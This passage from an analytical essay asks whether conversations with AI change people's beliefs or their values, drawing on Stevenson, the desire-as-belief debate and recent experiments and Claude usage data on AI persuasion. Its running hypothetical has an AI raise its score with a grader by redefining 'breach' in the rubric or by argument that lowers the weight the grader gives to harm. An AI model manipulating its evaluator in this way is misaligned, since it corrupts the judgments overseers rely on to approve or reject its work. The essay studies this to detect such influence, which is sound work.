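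Stevenson identified another way to change attitudes, which he called a persuasive definition. The speaker gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning without changing its emotional force. In one of his examples, people have come to admire "culture", by which they mean wide reading and a knowledge of the arts. Someone then tells them that *true* culture is imaginative sensitivity. If people accept this definition, they transfer their admiration to that quality.

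An AI could raise its score by redefining a term in the grader's rubric. Suppose the grader gives a "breach of users' trust" a weight of 40 and a probability of 0.20. The AI argues that a *real* breach occurs only when someone outside the customer base sees the data. If the grader agrees, the probability of a breach falls to 0.05 and the score rises to +4, even though the grader still expects the same events.

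The stipulation test can fail here in the opposite direction from the earlier cases. If the company asks the grader to assume a 0.20 probability of a breach, the grader rejects the release, and the weight the grader gives a breach seems unchanged. Yet the grader no longer minds much when one customer reads another's drafts, which used to count as a breach. The company can reveal this change by describing the event without the word "breach". Even then, some redefinitions are improvements, since the grader may have used the term carelessly and been glad to hear a better account of it.

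Vivid experience is probably the hardest case to classify. The grader who took data leaks more seriously after reading victims' accounts would still give them more weight even if we stipulated how often leaks happen and how much harm they do. That looks like a change of value, but if the accounts taught the grader what a leak is like, in Paul's sense, the grader also learned something. Waiting to see whether the weight falls again wouldn't settle the question, because a grader whose concern fades after a month may have recovered from a strong emotion or forgotten something true.

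### If values are beliefs about what is good

The desire-as-belief thesis would remove the distinction between a change of values and a change of beliefs. It holds that a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. On the view usually credited to David Hume, by contrast, beliefs and desires are different kinds of state, because beliefs represent how the world is and desires move people to act.

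David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996) that this conflicts with the standard theory of rational belief and choice. Let A be a claim such as "the release goes out", and let G be the claim that A would be good. V(A) is how much the person desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is her degree of belief. The thesis is

V(A) = P(G)

Lewis added a premise called invariance, which is that learning A doesn't change how much a person desires A. If the thesis holds both before and after she learns A, invariance implies that her belief in G must also stay the same:

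P(G | A) = P(G)

So A and G must be independent, and new evidence can easily make them dependent. Suppose the grader gives A and G a probability of ½ each and treats them as independent, which makes the four combinations equally likely. The grader then learns that at least one of the two is true, which leaves three combinations, each with a probability of ⅓. The probability of G is now ⅔, but the probability of G given A is still ½. The thesis and invariance can no longer both hold, and Lewis concluded that the thesis was false except in trivial cases.

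Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that Lewis mixed two kinds of claim. They describe each possible world as a pair made up of the plain facts and the truths about value. If a person treats these two parts as independent, learning a plain fact never changes her beliefs about value, and the thesis and invariance are compatible for suitable factual claims. "At least one of A and G is true" isn't a plain fact, since it is also about value.

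Bradley and List think the invariance premise should be given up when facts and values are correlated in someone's mind. In their example, people judge athletes by a decathlon but aren't sure how much each event should count. Someone who jumps well and sprints badly will prefer a world where jumping counts for more. If she learns that she will sprint well, her preference may reasonably reverse. Lewis's argument therefore works only when one of its premises is implausible.

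Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, go further and show that invariance contradicts the decision theory Lewis was using. In that theory, the desirability of a claim A is roughly how welcome the news of A would be. Someone already certain of A gains nothing from hearing it, so the desirability of A has to change as A becomes more probable. Stefánsson and Bradley still reject versions of the thesis on which things are simply good or not good, but they defend a version with many levels of goodness. They also defend a related view from Broome (1991), *Desire, belief and expectation*, that a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness.

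Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that one can't rescue the thesis just by switching to a decision theory based on what acts cause. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, try to avoid Lewis's conclusion by proposing that what is good may depend partly on the agent's own state of mind. Lewis's argument at least doesn't show that every version of the thesis is incoherent.

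Broome's version fits the grader's formula well. Suppose the grader thinks the harm's true weight is equally likely to be 20 or 60, so the expected weight is 40. An argument from the AI then makes the grader 90% confident that the weight is 20, which lowers the expected weight to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24. With a 0.20 probability of harm, the score rises from −2 to +1.2 and the grader approves. On this view the AI has changed only beliefs, some about what will happen and some about how much it matters.

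The accuracy criterion would then be complete. An informed judgment requires true beliefs, which would now include true beliefs about what is good. There would be one correct weight, so nobody would have to choose between a fixed and a moving baseline. If the correct weight were 20, the AI would have improved the grader's judgment, and if it were 60, the AI would have made it worse.

But someone would have to know the correct weight, which is the kind of judgment Tarsney wanted to leave to the listener. A developer who was sure the correct weight was 20 could train an AI to persuade every grader to come down to 20 and describe this as correcting an error.

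There may also be no correct weight. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out that desire-as-belief doesn't require any claims about value to be true. They could all be false or indeterminate, in which case there would be nothing for a grader's beliefs about value to get right. Or "good" could mean whatever satisfies the grader's own considered desires. The correct weight would then depend on those desires, so an AI that changed them would also change the correct weight, which would bring back the moving baseline.

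Beliefs about value would also remain harder to check than beliefs about harm. A company can compare the share of comparable releases that went wrong with the grader's estimate of 0.20, but it has no similar record of how much each incident mattered. So even a company that accepts desire-as-belief has a reason to score the AI's factual claims for accuracy and handle the AI's influence on the weight in some other way.

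## What experiments and usage data show about AI and human values

To show that an AI changed someone's values, researchers would need to measure those values before and after the AI tried to influence them, track the person's beliefs separately, and compare the person with others who weren't exposed to the AI. Most experiments on AI persuasion instead record a single answer, such as how strongly someone agrees with a policy. That answer expresses an attitude in Stevenson's broad sense, so it can change because the person's beliefs changed, their values changed, or both.

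### Attitudes towards policies and causes

Conversations with AI can change attitudes. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 18,978 conversations in which AI systems competed with professional canvassers, championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues and could earn £1,000 bonuses. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

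Much of this advantage seems to come from supplying more information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. That suggests the AI persuaded donors largely by changing their beliefs. But a large amount of information can also change what people pay attention to, and the donors may have come to care more about the children as well as learning more about them.

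*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how far people agreed with political statements, and found that 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. This doesn't show whether their beliefs or their values changed, since people can remember a fact for years and lose a new enthusiasm within days. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models changed people's opinions when researchers told the models to argue for a side, but ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. That is reassuring about an AI with no stake in the answer, but an AI whose training rewards approval might learn to argue for a side without being told to.

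Covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, a second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

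Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. But a grader has to read the AI's case for its own work as part of the job, so the larger effect is arguably the better guide for a software review. Neither figure separates changes in beliefs from changes in values, however. Someone who comes to support a policy may now expect it to eliminate fewer jobs, or may care less about job losses.

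An AI can also influence people while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes further work in which opinionated assistants changed people's minds on a range of social issues, and notes that users are often unaware of the influence. Awareness may not help much. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased assistants shifted attitudes even though the researchers had warned users about the bias.

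A grader who lets an AI draft part of a review could be open to the same influence. But whether people think social media is "good for society" depends on both what they believe it does and which effects matter to them, so a survey that asks only for their overall verdict can't show whether the assistant changed their beliefs or their values.

Beliefs are easier to study when they can be checked against facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in it. Later corrections reversed the increase, and instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories.

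Neither remedy works as well for values, because there may be no fact to correct them with, and an AI can change how much someone cares about something without saying anything false.

### Moral judgments after a five-minute conversation

Teng and colleagues tried to study values more directly. Their 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, read one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They rated each case from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating. In the four control rounds, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight cases again.

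The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one of the two at random if it was exactly 5. Only 26 of the returning participants had cases of both kinds. Their average ratings were as follows.

| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
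| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47, ratings in the leniency condition fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. The changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that the effect grew with time.

When a participant's first rating determines which way the chatbot argues, regression to the mean can look like persuasion. Suppose a participant's settled view of a case is 5, but their answer is equally likely to be 4 or 6. If they answer 6, the chatbot argues for leniency, and if they answer 4, it argues for strictness. Their next answer will average 5 even if the chatbot has no effect, so it will appear to have moved them one point in the direction it argued. Averaging all the control cases together hides this shift, because the falls from 6 cancel out the rises from 4.

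Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating control cases that started above 5 from those that started below it. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings that the chatbot tried to change did, which supports an immediate effect. But the control conversations were about something else, so only the persuasive conversations gave participants a reason to reconsider the case, and reconsidering it might be enough to moderate an extreme rating. A neutral conversation about the same case would have been a better control.

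The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up two weeks later, control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, as regression to the mean would predict, while those in the leniency condition held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion persisted. However, the leniency group's ratings had already fallen by the second rating, so the two groups may have ended up with similar ratings. Comparing each group's total change from the first rating to the follow-up would show how much of the lasting change was due to the chatbot.

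Even if the chatbot did change the ratings, it may have done so by changing how participants imagined the cases, since a one-sentence description leaves out most of the facts. The chatbot had instructions to argue for strictness by raising things such as foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the number of people affected, and for leniency by raising motives, pressure and whether the consequences could be undone. A participant who started to imagine that the manager had promoted the relative under pressure and could easily reverse the decision might judge the manager less harshly without caring any less about fairness.

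Stipulating these details before and after the conversation, as in the test with a stipulated probability, would help to separate the two explanations. Testing new cases would also help, because someone who now cares less about favouritism should judge other favouritism more leniently, but the participants rated only the original eight cases. Their ratings of how much punishment people deserved changed less consistently than their moral ratings, and didn't fall significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency. Teng and colleagues suggest that this was because they had told the chatbot to target judgments of immorality, and because punishment is a separate kind of response.

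The choice of cases also limits what the experiment can show about deeply held values. Teng and colleagues used cases that people in a pilot study had found moderately immoral, so that ratings could move in either direction. The pilot participants were only moderately confident in their judgments. A grader may have much firmer views about whether exposing customers' private messages is acceptable.

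Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That may be true, but people can like someone they know is arguing for a position. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have tested this more directly.

### Comparing people with a target whose values are fixed

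*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that resembles the accuracy criterion. A persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. If the target learned the right two of those four, it would choose the persuader's favourite, but if it learned all four, it would choose a different proposal.

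If the target's values stay fixed, a persuader can win only by leading the target away from their informed judgment. Changing the target's values could remove that conflict by changing the informed judgment itself. In one game, the target values fast development and public trust, and Proposal B increases both. A persuader who prefers Proposal A can hide the facts about B. The persuader could also convince the target not to care about public trust, so that B's effect on trust would no longer count in its favour even if the target knew everything.

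Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with OpenAI's model o3 in three experiments. In the first, the target was a program with fixed values that responded only to relevant facts. When o3 was shown the program's information and values, it won 65% of games, but it won only 6% when it had to find them out by asking. Humans won 22% and 29% in the same two conditions. In the second experiment, human targets played a role with values the researchers assigned. In the third, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey before the game.

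For the experiments with human targets, Moore and colleagues also calculated how often the same conversations would have persuaded the program. The table combines games in which persuaders could see the target's knowledge and values with games in which they couldn't.

| Persuader | Target's values | Actual success | Predicted success with fixed values | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Assigned | 58% | 9% | 49 points |
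| Humans | Assigned | 35% | 1% | 34 points |
| o3 | Their own | 66% | 12% | 54 points |
| Humans | Their own | 45% | 4% | 41 points |

Moore and colleagues infer from the large gaps in the third experiment that the persuaders probably changed how much the targets cared about different effects. But letting people use their own values instead of playing a role widened the gap by only 5 points for o3 and 7 for humans, so most of it may have other causes. For example, when two proposals seemed equally good, the program always kept its original choice, whereas people sometimes switched to the one the persuader wanted.

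The survey was also a rough measure of values. It reduced each target's answers to liking, disliking or being indifferent to an effect, so it didn't show how much one effect mattered compared with another. Of the 370 games completed in the third experiment, Moore and colleagues excluded 224 because the target's first choice, before any persuasion, didn't match the survey. Only 41 of the remaining games had o3 as the persuader. Repeating the survey after each game would measure changes in values more directly, provided that the survey could detect small changes in how much an effect mattered to the target.

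In one conversation that Moore and colleagues describe as an apparent attempt to reframe the target's values, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. This is a claim about what the controls do, so a target who accepted it could come to oppose the controls while caring about safety as much as before.

### Appealing to values people already have

Some persuaders appeal to a person's existing values without trying to change them. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) examines this in discussions from 2013 to 2015 on ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. Posters award a symbol called a delta to commenters who persuade them. No AI took part in the discussions, but a language model labeled which of 19 values, such as achievement or concern for others,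 each person expressed.

The match between the poster's values and those a commenter expressed predicted success when measured over the whole conversation, but not when measured in the commenter's first reply. The odds of a delta fell by about a third for each additional standard deviation of distance between the two people's expressed values. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh suggest that successful commenters increasingly emphasised values that the poster had already expressed. They also found that commenters did slightly better with posters whose values resembled those the commenters usually expressed.

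Such a conversation could change a poster's mind without changing their values, much as Williams's deliberative route starts from what already motivates a person. But the study can't show that this happened. Its final measure combines everything both people wrote, so the match could improve because either of them changed. The improvement may also partly reflect the agreement that followed successful persuasion. The labels describe what people expressed in a discussion, and Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh caution that they aren't direct observations of anyone's inner priorities.

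In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested a similar technique with AI. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then rank them again. There was no single correct order, because investors can reasonably differ over how to weigh growth against risk. For half the participants, the AI adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their values and personal circumstances, but kept the recommendation and underlying evidence the same.

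This tailoring raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. So a company couldn't rely on graders' ratings of an AI to tell how much the AI had influenced them.

The evidence was the same, so new facts about the companies probably don't explain the difference. The AI might have made people care more about growth, or it might have reminded them that they already did. Dietrich and List's account of salience would fit the second explanation, and a checklist test like the one for the grader could help tell the two apart.

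### Measuring beliefs and decisions separately

A few recent experiments measure more than one kind of change. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured attitudes and political behaviour separately and found that AI conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour. But a change in either beliefs or values can change a person's actions, just as it can change an evaluator's verdict, so the effects on behaviour alone don't show which one changed.

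In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) measured beliefs separately from the decisions that depend on them. They surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. Some learned the actual rate of past inflation, some talked to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances, some did both, and the rest did neither. They then asked participants about their beliefs and spending plans.

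The AI generally recommended cutting back on spending. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty, their explanations of inflation and their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. Gorodnichenko and Heil think many households know what to expect but don't know how to respond.

A change that beliefs about the world don't explain may still not be a change of values. Someone who spends less after talking to the AI may want the same things as before and have a better idea of how to get them. Similarly, an evaluator could learn that delaying a release is a sensible response to a known risk. In the grader's formula, a new verdict with the same probability p would seem to require a new weight w, even if the evaluator's values hadn't changed. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to measure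 beliefs about what each action would achieve as well as beliefs about what is likely to happen.

### What people ask of Claude

Experiments can show what an AI can do, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team classified the conversations with language models to avoid reading users' private messages.

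Sharma and colleagues explain what they were looking for with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort this person's beliefs by leading them to think the land is degraded scrub when it is a forest with endangered species. Or the person might know the facts but, under unconscious pressure from the AI, adopt the view that economic needs should override environmental protection, which the researchers call an inauthentic value judgment. Finally, the person might still value the forest but ask the AI to write a public comment that fails to express this, so their action doesn't match their values.

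The example separates beliefs from values more clearly than most research on persuasion does. Sharma and colleagues call a judgment "inauthentic" when it doesn't fit the person's own values, by which they mean deeper principles that guide someone across many situations. But if the AI changed those principles too, the judgment in favour of clearing the forest would fit the new ones. Applying the definition therefore requires the same choice between earlier and later values as applying the accuracy criterion.

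A transcript rarely shows someone's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For beliefs, they looked at whether the AI did things such as confirming a delusion or making something up. For value judgments, they looked at whether users relied on the AI to make moral judgments for them, and for actions, whether users left important personal decisions to the AI or sent messages it had written for them.

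Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was less common, but each occurred in more than 0.01%. When the researchers included moderate cases and all three kinds of distortion, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% in those about software development. The low rate for software may not apply to a grader reviewing a release, because users in most software conversations probably don't have to decide how much a harm to other people matters.

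In the conversations with potential for distorted value judgments, users typically asked questions like whether they were in the wrong. The AI often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner toxic, and users rarely objected. These conversations show people relying on the AI's judgment, but that doesn't mean their values changed. Someone who already thinks cruelty is wrong may only want to know whether their partner's behaviour was cruel. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a judgment of someone's character can concern either facts or values.

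They also looked for "actualised" distortion, meaning signs within a conversation that the harm had happened. They found it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgments in none.

### Why regret is a poor detector

Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding from this that AI didn't distort anyone's value judgments. They relied on signs such as users acting on false beliefs or expressing regret, and could see only what users wrote in the same conversation. Someone who regretted the AI's influence a month later, or told only a friend, would not appear in the results.

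People regret a choice when it conflicts with what they care about, so an AI that changes what they care about can also remove the reason for regret. In the forest example, people can still detect the other kinds of distortion. Someone who thought the land was scrub can visit it, see the trees and regret supporting the development. Someone whose AI-written comment misrepresented them can reread it and object. But someone who has stopped caring about the forest can see the trees, reread the comment and still be satisfied with both.

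The results for beliefs and actions fit this explanation. Users who had sent messages written by the AI often regretted it immediately, and some said the messages didn't sound like them. They could object because they still had their own values. Most users with distorted beliefs went on believing what the AI had confirmed because they hadn't discovered the mistake, but someone whose values had changed might have no mistake to discover.

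Checking for regret can also detect a small change in the grader's weight and miss a larger one. Suppose an AI lowers the weight from 40 to 32 and persuades the grader that the probability of harm is 0.10 when it is 0.20. The grader approves the release at 6 − 3.2 = +2.8. When the grader learns the true probability, the score falls to 6 − 6.4 = −0.4, and the grader regrets approving the release. If the AI had lowered the weight to 20, the score would be 6 − 4 = +2 at the true probability, so the grader would still approve and have no such regret.

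Finding no cases in 1.5 million conversations does little to rule out changes in users' values. By a standard statistical rule, it puts the rate of detectable cases below about two in a million. But if only one in a thousand affected users revealed the change in the same conversation, the true rate could be as high as about 0.2%, roughly four times the rate Sharma and colleagues found for beliefs. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented for illustration, and the true rate could also be zero.

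People sometimes regret a change in their values, usually because the change was partial or has worn off. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found some with signs of actualised distortion in value judgments. Users gave these a thumbs-up less often than average. But the researchers identified such cases partly by looking for regret, so they were more likely to find dissatisfied users than users who were content with their new values.

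People can also regret a choice that they weren't manipulated into. Alice may ask her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, then regret it on a difficult evening, even though the plan still serves what she cares about most. A company that treated every regret as evidence of manipulation would sometimes blame an AI for helping people in the way they had asked.

User approval is also a poor warning sign, since conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of human preferences like those developers use to train AI assistants. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such influence, selecting the responses the model scored highest did not substantially change the rate of harmful ones. Training on such preferences might therefore do little to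 stop an AI from influencing values, even if it didn't strongly encourage the AI to do so.

Instead of relying on regret, researchers could compare randomly chosen groups, as Velez and colleagues did for attitudes to economic policy. They could first record how much weight graders give to different values, then have half the graders read the AI's explanations for several months while the other half read plain test results. Everyone would then judge the same unfamiliar releases, with the probability and consequences of harm specified. If the groups started with similar weights but ended with different ones, that would be evidence of the AI's influence, even if every grader was happy with the result.
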